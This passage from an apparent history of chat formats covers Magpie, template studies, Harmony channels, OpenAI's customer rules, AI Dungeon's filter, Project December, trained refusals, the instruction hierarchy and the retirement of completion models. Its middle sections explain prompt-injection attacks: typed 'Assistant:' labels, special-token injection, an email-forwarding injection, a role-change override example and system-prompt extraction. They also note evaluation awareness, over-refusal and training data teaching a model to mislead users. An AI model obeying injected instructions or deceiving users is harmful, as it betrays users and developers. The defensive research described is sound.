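After this training, the model can still write the user's part. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, only the part of the template that comes before a user's message. With no question to answer, the model wrote one. The researchers then added the cue for the assistant, and the same model answered. They produced 4 million pairs of instructions and responses this way and used them to train other models. In longer conversations, the smaller of their two models sometimes failed to stay in the user's role.

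Xu and colleagues found that the method worked even for models whose chat training didn't include predicting the user's words. They suspect that such models memorize something about the instructions anyway. The models may also have learned from the many questions in their original training text. Either way, a chat model writes the assistant's part because the text ends with the assistant's cue. In its ChatML document, OpenAI shows a request to autocomplete a user's unfinished sentence about breakfast, but says it didn't allow this.

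A chat model's version of a user isn't very realistic, however. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) reversed the usual training and taught base models to write the user's messages in about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations. On their measure of how varied the opening messages were, real users scored 94.0%, the new 8-billion-parameter model scored 94.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, told to act like a user, scored 74.4%. Starting from a base model also worked better than starting from a chat model. Training a model on one side of the conversation evidently makes it a worse starting point for learning the other side, though it doesn't remove the ability altogether.

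### Typed labels and special tokens

Labels such as "Human:" and "Assistant:" are ordinary text, so users can type them. In a carelessly built application, a user could write a question, two line breaks, "Assistant:" and a fake answer in which the assistant agrees to something. After the application joins the messages, the text is identical to that of a conversation in which the assistant really gave that answer.

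Anthropic's format for system prompts had a similar weakness. When Anthropic added support for them in Claude 2.1, the system prompt was whatever text came before the first "Human:". Anthropic promised that the model would follow instructions there more closely, but in his post *Claude*, the programmer Simon Willison saw warning signs of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model processes.

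ChatML's markers are special tokens, which have reserved numbers in the model's vocabulary. The provider's software inserts these numbers directly. If a user types the text of a marker, the software can split it into ordinary tokens, so the model doesn't receive the marker's reserved number. *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (Willison, 2024) gives an example from Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. The marker for the assistant's turn is token 32001, but the same characters in a user's message should become six ordinary tokens.

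When a user types the characters that spell a special token, many programs convert them into the real token. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the result to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the website runs them. OpenAI's ChatML document warns of the same risk when a conversation is written as one raw string. Microsoft told developers to prevent users from including special tokens in their input.

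Special tokens make it harder to forge a message, but they don't stop a user from writing "ignore your instructions". In July 2023, OpenAI said that its chat endpoint "helps lower the risk" of prompt injection because developers could keep user content separate from instructions. This claim is reasonable because the markers show which text came from whom, but the model still has to learn to use that information.

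### When the template is missing or wrong

A company that sells access to a chat model applies the template on its own servers. People who run an open model themselves must make sure their software uses the right template, and templates differ between models. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026), a study of ways to generate training data, used five open chat models with five different formats. Qwen2.5 uses ChatML, Llama 3.1 puts the role in a header, Mistral marks instructions with brackets, Phi-3 has a marker for each role, and DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter chat model uses the plain words "User:" and "Assistant:".

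Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, tested how much of the assistant's way of talking about itself depends on the template. The experiment covered eight small chat models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and the base models they came from. Each model answered ten prompts that invited it to talk about itself, ten times per prompt. Claude Opus 4.8 then checked whether each response contained a disclaimer, such as "I'm just a language model", or claimed an inner life, for instance with "I feel". The averages were:

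| Model and format | Disclaimers | Claims of an inner life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, plain text | 12% | 5.5% |
| Chat model, plain text | 36% | 15% |
| Chat model, chat template | 53% | 1% |

The two chat rows come from the same models, so the template caused the difference between them. Without it, the chat models still disclaimed three times as often as base models, so some of the effect of training didn't depend on the template. Maczan also compared the models' activations. On average, a chat model's activations without the template were 38% of the way from the base model's to its own with the template. The test used only ten prompts, and larger models may depend on the template to a different degree.

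A missing template can also make a model worse at following a required format. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) had models screen job applicants, with and without their templates. It recorded how often the output was valid, and how often the decision changed when a résumé presented the same qualifications differently:

| Model | Valid output, plain text | Valid output, template | Changed decisions, plain text | Changed decisions, template |
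| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.2% | 78.1% | 35.7% | 29.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.1% | 55.1% | 36.3% | 28.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 28.7% | 57.6% | 36.3% | 45.6% |

All three models gave more valid output with the template. It made the Llama models' decisions somewhat steadier, but Gemma's became less steady.

The right template doesn't always improve accuracy. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on 200 mathematics questions, each after one worked example, and the template lowered accuracy for all six. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) studied how extra documents in a prompt affect answers. Adding the template raised Llama 3's accuracy from 14.6% to 67.5% with no documents but lowered it from 67.9% to 35.2% with 14. When the researchers also changed the maximum length of the reply, accuracy was 77.7% with no documents and 80.8%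 with 14. Many of the template's apparent failures were therefore probably replies that had been cut off. A chat model tends to answer in full sentences, and a test designed for short completions may end the reply before it reaches the answer.

Clear instructions can partly replace the markers. *The Price of Format* (2025) had chat models write 32 answers to each of 805 questions and used a reward model to pick the best. Prompts with an instruction in ordinary language scored higher than the full template. Because only the best answer counted, the test favored formats that produce more varied answers, but it still shows that the models could follow instructions without special tokens. Some habits also persist without the template. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) ran base and chat models with and without it and found that the format neither created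 nor removed sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user.

Template mistakes are easy to miss because the model still writes fluent text. *Ekka* (2026) examined 70 errors that produced bad results without warning in two popular programs for running models. About a quarter came from mistakes in how the programs defined or configured the models, a category that includes wrong chat templates. The choice of template can also affect safety research. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) looked for signs that gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, could tell when it was being tested. The signs were substantially stronger with the default template than with two substitutes.

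Leaving out the template during further training can do more lasting damage. *The Future of Facts* (2026) first trained chat models on plain sentences to teach them new facts, and the models became much worse at following instructions. The paper then wrapped each sentence as a user's message, with no assistant reply, to keep the models used to the chat format.

### Tool calls and hidden reasoning

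The first chat templates only had to separate the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the assistant's replies. Later models could also use tools, such as a web browser, and write out their reasoning before answering. Developers added new kinds of message for both, which the model writes as text, just as it writes its replies.

Harmony, the format OpenAI designed for its gpt-oss models, has five roles. In OpenAI's guide to the format, the system message contains basic information such as the current date and how much the model should reason. The developer message contains the instructions that people usually call a system prompt, along with descriptions of the available tools. The other roles are user, assistant and tool, and the role also determines whose instructions take priority in a conflict. The assistant can write in three channels:

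| Channel | What the model writes there | Should the user see it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analysis | Its reasoning, and usually calls to built-in tools | No |
| Commentary | Calls to the developer's own functions, and sometimes a short note about what it is about to do | Only the note |
| Final | The answer | Yes |

In one of the guide's examples, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, and the developer has provided a function that looks it up. The text again ends with a cue for the assistant. The model first writes in the analysis channel that it needs the function. It then starts another message in the commentary channel, addresses it to the function and fills in the city. The model ends this message with a special token for tool calls, and the software stops the model when it reaches that token.

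The developer's program reads the message, runs the function and adds the result, sunny and 20 degrees, to the text as a tool message. It then adds a new cue for the assistant and runs the model again. The model can now write an answer in the final channel and end it with a different special token, which marks the end of the turn. The model has continued two separate texts to produce what can look to the user like one reply.

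The software also controls which reasoning stays in the text. While the model is using tools, its earlier reasoning has to stay so that the model can continue from it. After the model gives a final answer, the software should remove that reasoning before the user's next question. If our user then asks about tomorrow's weather, the text will include the model's previous answer but not the reasoning that led to it.

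OpenAI advises developers not to show users the analysis channel, which contains the model's reasoning, because it hasn't trained the reasoning to the same safety standards as the answers. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* adds that the reasoning could reveal a developer's private instructions. A program that puts reasoning in the wrong channel could show it to users by accident.

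A format with this many parts is also easier to get wrong. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss won't work correctly without Harmony, and its *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* says that a badly formatted prompt will at least make the model worse at calling functions. Most developers never have to deal with this, because the company running the model converts their messages.

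## What the chat format let providers control

The company that converts a chat into text can also train the model to treat each role differently. It can train the assistant to refuse certain requests, and to follow the developer when the developer and the user want different things. OpenAI could do neither with the original GPT-3, which had no assistant character to refuse requests and received everything as a single piece of text, with no separate roles for the developer and the user. OpenAI therefore relied mainly on controlling its customers to limit how the model was used.

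### Rules for customers

OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, instead of releasing the model for anyone to run, partly so that it could respond to misuse. In its 2020 announcement, OpenAI said it would close the accounts of customers who used the API for harassment, spam, radicalization or astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign).

Reviewers asked who would use each application, how open-ended it was and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI considered an application safer if a person checked the output, if it stuck to one topic, or if it limited the length of inputs and outputs. A tool that writes product descriptions from a form could meet these conditions far more easily than a chatbot that talks about anything. The rules left a lot to the reviewers' judgment. Packt's *Understanding use case guidelines*, part of a handbook for GPT-3 developers, told readers that the only way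 to find out whether OpenAI would allow an application was to submit it.

On OpenAI's developer forum, the answer in *Is it allowed if I use the API* ruled out open-ended conversational AI. It said there was too high a risk that people would become attached to the chatbot, misuse it or ask it for medical or legal advice. In *Safety guidance*, a developer building an open-ended chatbot called Raven listed the subjects that seemed to be off limits: legal, medical and financial advice, romantic or sexual conversation, and mental health, including loneliness. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released to the public in 2022, is the kind of product these rules were meant to prevent.

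Some developers thought the rules were arbitrary. In another forum thread, *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, one complained that OpenAI had changed them when an application was already half built. A reply explained that the guidelines required chatbots to have a clear business purpose or benefit to users, because a chatbot might give false medical information, encourage self-harm or express prejudice. The developer answered that a character in a game was unlikely to mislead anyone about their health, and suspected that OpenAI banned "non-platonic" conversation to avoid bad publicity. But another developer had seen an unfiltered chatbot give good travel advice for Hawaii and also say that it wasn't racist to use a racist word.

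Customers had to do much of the checking themselves. OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* reminded people that they were using "the raw model", without a filter for biased or negative responses, and told them to review each output before sharing it. AI21, which also sold access to language models, had similar rules. AI21 Studio's *Usage Guidelines* prohibited applications from automatically posting the model's text anywhere more than 100 people might see it.

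### AI Dungeon's filter

AI Dungeon, a text adventure game from the Utah startup Latitude, gave the public something close to plain text completion. A player typed an action or a line of dialogue, and the model wrote what happened next. OpenAI required most customers to use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but exempted Latitude, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021).

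In April 2021, OpenAI said that a new monitoring system had found players using the game to generate sexual stories involving children, and told Latitude to take immediate action. Latitude responded on 26 April, according to Utah Business.

The new filter made obvious mistakes. Players complained that they couldn't mention an "8-year-old laptop" without triggering the filter. In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, a player describes a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, which the filter flagged just after a swear word. When the same player played as a mother, the game blocked her from hugging her children goodbye before work. Other players posted screenshots of material the filter should have caught but hadn't.

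Many players were more upset about privacy. Latitude's staff could read private stories that the filter had flagged, and if a flag looked correct, they might read the player's other stories too. Some people had used the game to write about their own experience of abuse. A security flaw also exposed every story in the game. The player who found it analyzed 188,000 adventures and told Wired that 31% contained words suggesting they were sexually explicit. Angry players said they were canceling their subscriptions.

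Latitude later apologized. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, it said OpenAI had made it choose between building its own filter very quickly and adopting OpenAI's, which was too strict for an adventure game because it also blocked fantasy violence. The two companies disagree about who raised the problem. Latitude says it noticed the stories players were publishing and started the discussions with OpenAI. Both companies had an interest in appearing to have acted first.

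Latitude also admitted that its system had banned some players for text they hadn't written. Both the data Latitude had used for further training and OpenAI's base model contained unsafe material, so the model sometimes introduced it into a story by itself. Filters and bans did not make the model less likely to write such material.

Latitude stopped reading players' stories in August 2021. That month it announced an agreement with OpenAI that would reduce incorrect flags, in an update quoted by Techdirt. It later changed its main provider. In AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?*, it now promises not to flag, suspend or ban anyone for unpublished single-player stories.

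### The end of Project December's access

Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer, launched the chat website Project December in 2020. He told the podcast DevNews that the underlying technology only completed text and his site used it to create a conversation. Anyone could pay $5 for an account and talk to a ready-made character, such as Samantha, a friendly companion named after the AI in the film *Her*.

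Users could also create characters. The San Francisco Chronicle's story *The Jessica Simulation* describes how Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian writer, entered a few of Spock's lines from *Star Trek* and got a character who sounded just like Spock but spoke in new sentences. He then entered a paragraph he had written about his fiancée, Jessica, who had died eight years earlier, along with some of her old messages, and had a ten-hour conversation with the resulting character.

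Rohrer wasn't an approved customer at first. One of his Twitter followers had sent him a login while OpenAI was still limiting GPT-3 to selected testers.

After the Chronicle's story brought attention to the site in 2021, Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity. According to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021), which draws on an interview in The Register, OpenAI worried that people could make racist or sexual chatbots. To let the site continue, it required an automated monitoring tool, among other conditions. Rohrer refused, and OpenAI began to cut off his access. He moved Samantha to weaker models, then shut it down.

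On 1 September, Rohrer posted that OpenAI had emailed him Samantha's "death sentence". Gadgets 360 (2021) quotes a post from ten days later accusing OpenAI of searching all prompts for the name "Samantha" and closing any matching accounts. OpenAI didn't respond to The Register's request for comment, so most of what we know about the dispute comes from Rohrer.

Rohrer argued that adults could decide for themselves whether to talk to an AI, and that nobody should monitor "the most private conversation you can have". This is a serious objection, and AI Dungeon's players had made it too. But Barbeau's long conversation with a simulation of someone he had loved shows why OpenAI might worry about attachment. OpenAI couldn't make Samantha safer through training, because the character existed only in the text that Rohrer's site sent to the model. OpenAI could ask Rohrer to monitor the conversations,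 or it could close his account.

### An assistant that can say no

A base model can write a refusal only when a refusal is a likely continuation of the text. If a story has a burglar teaching an apprentice to pick a lock, the next paragraph will probably continue the lesson. Adding a burglar with a guilty conscience could make a refusal more likely, but another user could remove that character.

In a chat, the assistant always speaks next, so the provider can train it on examples of requests it should decline. What it learns about one request may carry over to similar ones. Some of this caution seems to come from giving the assistant a polite character, as Askell and colleagues found with their 14 example conversations. But training a model to follow instructions isn't enough to make it decline harmful requests. InstructGPT was trained this way and also followed harmful instructions.

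ChatGPT was able to decline in its own voice. Kopytoff (2023), in *‘I can’t answer that’*, reported in February 2023 on how OpenAI wanted it to respond to "tricky topics" such as hate, violence and sex. Refusals give a provider a more flexible kind of control than the earlier methods:

| Method | When it takes effect | What can happen to a borderline request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Application review | Before launch | The provider rejects the whole product |
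| Content filter | Before or after the model writes | The software blocks the text |
| Account closure | After misuse | The customer loses access |
| Trained refusal | While the model writes | The assistant declines, asks a question or helps with part of it |

OpenAI relaxed its reviews as its models and other safeguards improved. OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list for GPT-3 in November 2021 and said its "progress with safeguards" had made this possible. It listed the early instruction models, a free content filter and the review of applications as improvements. In the same announcement it banned adult content because its system couldn't reliably distinguish harmful uses from acceptable ones, a problem AI Dungeon's filter had also had.

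According to the change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies*, developers who followed the rules no longer had to wait for approval as of October 2022. On 9 November, OpenAI also stopped requiring them to register their applications and said it would look for violations with automated and manual monitoring. It released ChatGPT three weeks later.

The timing suggests that OpenAI had become more confident in its models, but its monitoring may also have improved, and reviewing tens of thousands of developers individually must have been a lot of work. OpenAI also kept its older methods, and it advised other companies that offer language models to publish usage rules and build systems to enforce them.

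### Teaching the model whom to obey

Refusals help when the user asks for something the provider doesn't want the model to do. A different problem arises when several people give the model conflicting instructions. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an attack called a prompt injection on an assistant that can read and forward email. The user asks the assistant to read the latest message, which contains an instruction to forward every email in the inbox to a stranger, and the assistant does so.

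Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI compared a model that gives all text equal priority to a computer that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed that models should give the highest priority to the system message, which the developer writes, then to the user's messages, and last to text from tools, such as web pages and search results.

The model should still follow some instructions from the lower levels. If the developer has set it up as a car salesman and the user asks it to speak Spanish, it should do so, because the request fits the developer's purpose. If the user tells it to sell a car for $1, it should ignore the instruction, or refuse if it can't otherwise continue. Wallace and colleagues also say the car salesman shouldn't explain the Navier–Stokes equation, which describes how fluids move. The explanation wouldn't be dangerous, but the developer is paying for a model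 that sells cars, so the hierarchy protects the developer's business as well as the user's email.

To train the model to follow compatible instructions, the researchers had a language model write requests with several parts, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish. They split each request across different levels. The request for a poem might go in the system message, and the requirements of Spanish and 20 lines in the user's message. They then trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request.

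They trained the model to respond to conflicting instructions as though it had never seen the lower-level one. In one example, the developer asks the model for the main verbs in the user's text. The user writes that the model is now a greeting bot and should output only "Howdy, partner!" The correct answer is "are, output", the main verbs in the user's text.

The researchers got the correct answers for tasks like this one by adapting context distillation, the method Askell and colleagues had used to train a prompt into a model. They gave a model a system message warning it to treat any instructions in the text as data, and used GPT-4 to discard the examples where the attack still worked. They then trained the model on the remaining answers without the warning.

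The researchers also needed realistic attacks on a model that browses the web, so they trained a second model to write instructions for insertion into search results and rewarded it when it confused the first model. The first model then learned to answer the user's question as though the inserted text weren't there. For this version of the hierarchy, the researchers assumed that a model should never follow an instruction it finds on a website.

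They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version that had similar training but no examples of the hierarchy. Resistance to attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%, the largest gain in the main tests. The researchers had left some kinds of attack out of the training to test whether the model would resist those too, including attempts to steal a password from the system message, injections through tools other than browsing, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. Resistance to these improved by up to 34%. The two versions scored similarly on general tests such as TriviaQA and HellaSwag.

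Describing the hierarchy in the system message worked much less well than training the model to follow it, although combining the two sometimes gave the best results. The roles in a chat template evidently have little effect until the model has been trained to use them.

The jailbreak result is harder to interpret. According to the appendix, the researchers put the jailbreak text in the system message, which has the highest priority in their scheme. Learning to rank the levels would not by itself lead a model to resist that text. The training may have taught the model to resist text that looks like an attack, wherever it appears, which is useful but not quite the same as learning which messages take priority.

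Some of the training data also teaches the model to mislead users. In one example, a user asks what is in the first message of the chat, and the model should reply, "This is the first message of the chat." The researchers wanted it to act as though it couldn't see the system message. A refusal would also have kept the developer's secret, and would have better suited an honest assistant.

### OpenAI's order of authority

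OpenAI included a ranking like this in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The first edition, from May 2024, said that roles determine which instruction has priority in a conflict. OpenAI (2025) gave a fuller order in the April 2025 edition. Platform-level instructions, which come from OpenAI, rank highest, followed by developers' instructions and then users'. Guidelines, which are defaults that OpenAI has chosen for the model, rank below all of these.

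If the developer of an app for learning French tells the assistant to reply only in French, the assistant should stay in French even when a student asks for English, because the developer's instructions outrank the student's. If the developer hadn't mentioned language, the assistant could reply in English when the student asked. OpenAI's rules outrank the developer's instructions in the same way, so the assistant should not follow a developer's instruction to do something OpenAI prohibits.

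Some of OpenAI's defaults are at the developer or user level, and people have to override those explicitly. Cues in the context can also override guidelines. Under a guideline to write in a neutral tone, a student who kept making jokes could get a playful reply without asking for one. OpenAI said it preferred to put as many instructions as possible at the guideline level, to give users more freedom and avoid being paternalistic.

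Developers get broad latitude and can be stricter with users than OpenAI would be. OpenAI expected those who imposed "overly restrictive rules on end users" to become less competitive. That competitive pressure may work where users can easily switch to another app, but it is less reassuring for people using a chatbot chosen by their employer or bank.

### How much the roles help against prompt injection

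In July 2023, OpenAI claimed that its chat endpoint lowered the risk of prompt injection. That seems rather optimistic, since nine months later its own researchers, Wallace and colleagues, wrote that language models often gave system messages the same priority as text from untrusted users and third parties.

Keeping users' content separate from instructions also depends on how developers write their programs. Wallace and colleagues point out that a developer building a summarizing tool would typically put the instruction and the document in one message, so the model has no label showing where the developer's words end. They advise putting the instruction in the system message and the document in the user's message.

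A message's role label shows only where the message came from. In the first Model Spec, OpenAI described the user role as being for input from users and also as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". If you paste a letter into a chat and ask for a reply, your request and the letter have the same role. The model has to infer from the wording that the demands in the letter aren't yours.

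Programmers can make a database treat whatever someone types into a web form purely as data. A language model uses every token in its input to predict the next one, so it can't separate data from instructions as strictly. Training makes the model less likely to follow a hidden instruction, but an attacker who can try thousands of times may still succeed.

The problem was still documented across "nearly every deployment surface" in 2026, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. That claim comes from the introduction to a paper that proposes a remedy, so it is evidence that the problem persists but not of how often attacks succeed. The paper proposes a five-level hierarchy and a training method that treats some violations as worse than others. Letting a web page override the platform's safety rules, for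 example, should count as more serious than a conflict between lower levels. According to the paper, no published method had trained a model on more than three or four levels.

Wallace and colleagues didn't expect training alone to be enough either, so they suggested combining it with safeguards outside the model, such as asking the user to approve certain actions. In the email example, a confirmation box could stop the theft even if the attack fooled the model, but only if the user read it. People who have to approve dozens of harmless actions may stop reading the boxes.

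### Refusing too much and too little

A model trained to reject some instructions may also refuse harmless requests. Wallace and colleagues tested for this with instructions that the model should follow. On most of the tests, the model with hierarchy training did nearly as well as the one without it, but it did worse on ordinary questions about the system message, such as whether the assistant has a certain tool, and on harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks.

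The researchers designed both tests to be difficult, and they didn't expect people to notice a difference in normal use. They thought more training data would fix the problem. Those expectations are reasonable, but the tests don't measure how often the model would mistakenly refuse real users.

These mistakes resemble those of AI Dungeon's filter, because the model responds to how a request looks rather than what the person wants. They usually do less damage in a chat, where someone whose assistant refuses to discuss an eight-year-old laptop can explain that it's a computer and probably won't lose an account over it. But a refusal can be harder to challenge than a published rule, since the user may not know whether it came from OpenAI, the developer or a misunderstanding.

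Refusal training can also be shallow, with a model refusing a direct request but complying when the same request is put in a different form. One possible reason is that refusing depends on the model staying in character, and the chat models in the *Assistant Axis* experiments didn't always stay in character. Wallace and colleagues thought their own models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks, and left open whether language models could become reliable enough for high-stakes work.

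### Was chat the safer product?

Companies may have chosen chat because it gave them more control. The evidence for this is strongest at Anthropic, where Askell and colleagues wanted an assistant for studying alignment, so a controllable character was part of the purpose from the beginning.

OpenAI's rules in 2020 and 2021 treated an open-ended chatbot as one of the riskier things a customer could build. The conversational format hadn't made GPT-3 safe, as an unfiltered chatbot that gave good travel advice had shown. OpenAI had to train a model's behavior before it could reasonably offer an open-ended chatbot to everyone.

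OpenAI's public explanations for moving to chat were mostly about usefulness. In *GPT-4 API general availability*, the 2023 post that recommended the chat endpoint to developers, OpenAI said that a more structured prompt often gave better results. It then mentioned flexibility, system messages, calls to outside functions and conversations with several turns. Only after these did it mention the lower risk of prompt injection, in a sentence beginning "It also helps". John Schulman similarly remembered chat as a clearer task for the people who trained the model, and Nick Turley called it the simplest thing to ship.

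The order of events supports OpenAI's explanation, although companies don't always give their real reasons and customers would rather hear about better results than about tighter control. OpenAI published its method for ranking the roles in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release, so that kind of control can't have been much of a reason for choosing the format. Trained refusals were available earlier and probably mattered, because they made it less risky to let anyone sign up. But if OpenAI had cared mainly about control, it could have kept to the narrow, reviewed applications of 2020, which were much easier to supervise than a chatbot open to anyone on almost any topic.

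## Which completion services closed and which remain

OpenAI opened its chat endpoint to developers in March 2023, and its last text completion models were due to shut down three and a half years later. Anthropic moved from completion to chat more gradually, and in 2026 it also stopped letting developers write the beginning of its assistant's replies. Text completion remains available mainly in code editors and in models people can download and run themselves.

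### A cheaper model on a new endpoint

The chat endpoint came with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a running list of the models it has withdrawn, also records what they cost. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $1.50 per million tokens of input and $2 per million tokens of output. Text-davinci-003, the newest instruction model on the completion endpoint, cost $20 per million tokens. If a developer sent a thousand requests of 900 tokens each and got 100 tokens back each time, the bill would be $20 with text-davinci-003 and $1.55 with the chat model. (The list gives prices ten times higher for the first version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. That looks like a slip, since OpenAI advertised the model at launch as ten times cheaper than its predecessors.)

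The completion endpoint still had the cheapest models, at $0.40 per million tokens for Ada and $0.50 for Babbage. But these were small versions of GPT-3, and the largest GPT-3 model cost as much as text-davinci-003. Developers who needed a capable model could avoid most of that cost by switching to chat, regardless of which format they preferred.

Code-davinci-002 was the first important completion model to be withdrawn. It belonged to Codex, OpenAI's family of models trained on computer code, and was the base model for text-davinci-002. Researchers used it for ordinary language as well as programming. OpenAI announced on 20 March 2023 that it would shut down the Codex models on 23 March, giving users three days to rewrite their software or finish their experiments. After complaints, it kept code-davinci-002 available to approved researchers, which probably explains why the model appears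 on OpenAI's list a second time, with a shutdown date in January 2024.

OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or legal compliance requires it to act faster.

### What the 97% figure measures

On 6 July 2023, OpenAI labeled the completion endpoint "legacy" and said it would retire the older models there in six months. It reported that the chat endpoint, then four months old, accounted for 97% of its "API GPT usage". That share doesn't show how many developers preferred the chat format itself, because the two endpoints didn't offer the same models at the same prices.

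OpenAI didn't say whether it was counting tokens, requests or customers. If it was counting tokens, the price difference alone could explain much of the result. Suppose customers had spent equal amounts on text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with the same mix of input and output as in the example above. A dollar bought about 13 times as many tokens from the chat model, so chat would have made up 93% of the total. For chat to reach 97%, customers would have had to spend about two and a half times as much on it as on completion. Completion would then still have brought in more than a quarter of the money.

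GPT-4 also attracted developers to the chat endpoint, where OpenAI sold it. Millions had asked for access since March, but OpenAI opened GPT-4 to all paying customers only on the day it published the 97% figure. Many of those who wanted GPT-4 therefore can't have contributed to that figure by using it, and the low price of GPT-3.5 Turbo probably mattered more.

For comparison, the same announcement covered OpenAI's embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers that a program can use to search for similar texts. One model, released in December 2022, accounted for 99.9% of embedding use by the following July. OpenAI described it as more capable and more cost-effective than the older ones. Developers still sent text and received numbers, so customers can abandon old models almost completely without a change in format.

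The figure also doesn't measure how many people were building chatbots. A program that sends a single message asking whether an email is a complaint counts as chat usage, and OpenAI recommended the chat endpoint for "a broad range of completion tasks" as well as for conversations. The 97% is good evidence that the old endpoint had become a small part of OpenAI's business, but it only weakly supports the claim that developers preferred messages to raw text.

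### OpenAI's reasons and the gaps it admitted

OpenAI wanted to get better results from structured prompts, lower the risk of prompt injection, and "optimize our compute capacity". A provider has to keep each model loaded on expensive chips, and a model with few customers leaves much of that hardware idle. The compute reason would apply to any unpopular model, and OpenAI has since retired many of its chat models too.

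It admitted that the chat endpoint still had two shortcomings. One was that the endpoint couldn't return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in its answer. A company sorting emails could use these to find doubtful cases, sending an email to a person if the model gave "complaint" a probability of 51% but handling it automatically at 99%. Zhao and colleagues' correction for biased few-shot prompts also needed the probability of each label.

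The other shortcoming was what OpenAI called "chattiness". A program may need only the word "complaint" but receive "Sure! This email looks like a complaint." On the completion endpoint, a few-shot prompt that listed emails with one-word labels made the extra words unlikely. OpenAI said it was working quickly to fix both problems.

### The shutdown of January 2024

The older models closed on 4 January 2024, but completion got one more generation. OpenAI replaced them like this:

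| Old model | Replacement | What the developer had to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ada and Babbage | babbage-002 | Nothing, because OpenAI switched them automatically |
| Curie and Davinci | davinci-002 | Nothing, because OpenAI switched them automatically |
| Text-davinci-003 and other instruction models | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Change the model's name in the program |
| A customer's own fine-tuned model | None | Train a new model on one of the replacements |

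Babbage-002 and davinci-002 were base models. OpenAI described gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as an InstructGPT-style model, trained much like text-davinci-003. The company said it had no plans to publicly release more models for the completion endpoint.

After an automatic switch, a prompt might not work as well as before. Lu and colleagues had found that an order of examples that worked well on one model often failed on another, so a developer who had tuned a prompt for Davinci might have had to tune it again.

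OpenAI also shut down its separate endpoints for search, classification and question answering in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out. On the day it shut down the old completion models, it also closed an endpoint that took a text and an instruction and returned an edited version. It told users of that endpoint to switch to a chat model.

Base models quickly became unfamiliar to developers. In *How to request the older models davinci-002 and babbage-002?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked for an example of how to use them. One reply explained what everyone who used GPT-3 in 2020 had to know, that the models would "continue and continue writing" unless the developer set a stop sequence and a length limit.

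### The last models on the list

In October 2024, OpenAI stopped letting customers train new versions of davinci-002 and babbage-002. On 26 September 2025, it announced that both models would close a year later, along with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. It described them as older models with declining usage. A further notice in April 2026 covered customers' fine-tuned versions and several models whose names end in "completions":

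| Model | Planned shutdown | Suggested replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 28 September 2026 | GPT-5.4 mini or GPT-5 mini |
| davinci-002 and babbage-002 | 28 September 2026 | GPT-5.4 mini or GPT-5 mini |
| Fine-tuned davinci-002 and babbage-002 | 23 October 2026 | GPT-5.4 mini |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-completions | 23 October 2026 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
| gpt-4-completions and gpt-4-turbo-completions | 23 October 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol |

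The names in the last two rows suggest that OpenAI also offered some chat models through the completion endpoint. None of the suggested replacements is a base model, so a customer who used davinci-002 to continue raw text had nothing similar to move to at OpenAI. Anyone who chose GPT-5 mini would soon have to move again, because OpenAI planned to close it on 11 December 2026.

In November 2026, OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns no longer included any of the models in the table. OpenAI keeps models on that list until their shutdown dates, so the last completion models probably closed on schedule, although the list doesn't record completed shutdowns. OpenAI had not announced a date for closing the completion endpoint itself, which may still exist with no publicly listed model available through it. OpenAI also says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model closes,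 so a few could still be using a completion model privately.

OpenAI told customers that the 2026 closures would improve reliability and make it simpler to choose a model. Several people objected in *Deprecation notice*, another thread on OpenAI's forum. One said that many developers had spent a disproportionate amount of time adapting fine-tuned models to their needs. Another said they would rather move to Mistral, Chinese or open models than fine-tune with OpenAI again. Most of the discussion was about chat and speech models, so it doesn't show that many people missed text completion.

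### Anthropic's completion endpoint

Anthropic had less to change, because its completion endpoint already required prompts to contain turns for a human and an assistant. The Messages API, which replaced that endpoint, puts the parts of the conversation into separate fields. In its migration guide, Anthropic converts a prompt that gives the date and then asks for three ways to cook apples. The date goes into the system prompt, the question goes into a user message, and the "Human:" label is removed.

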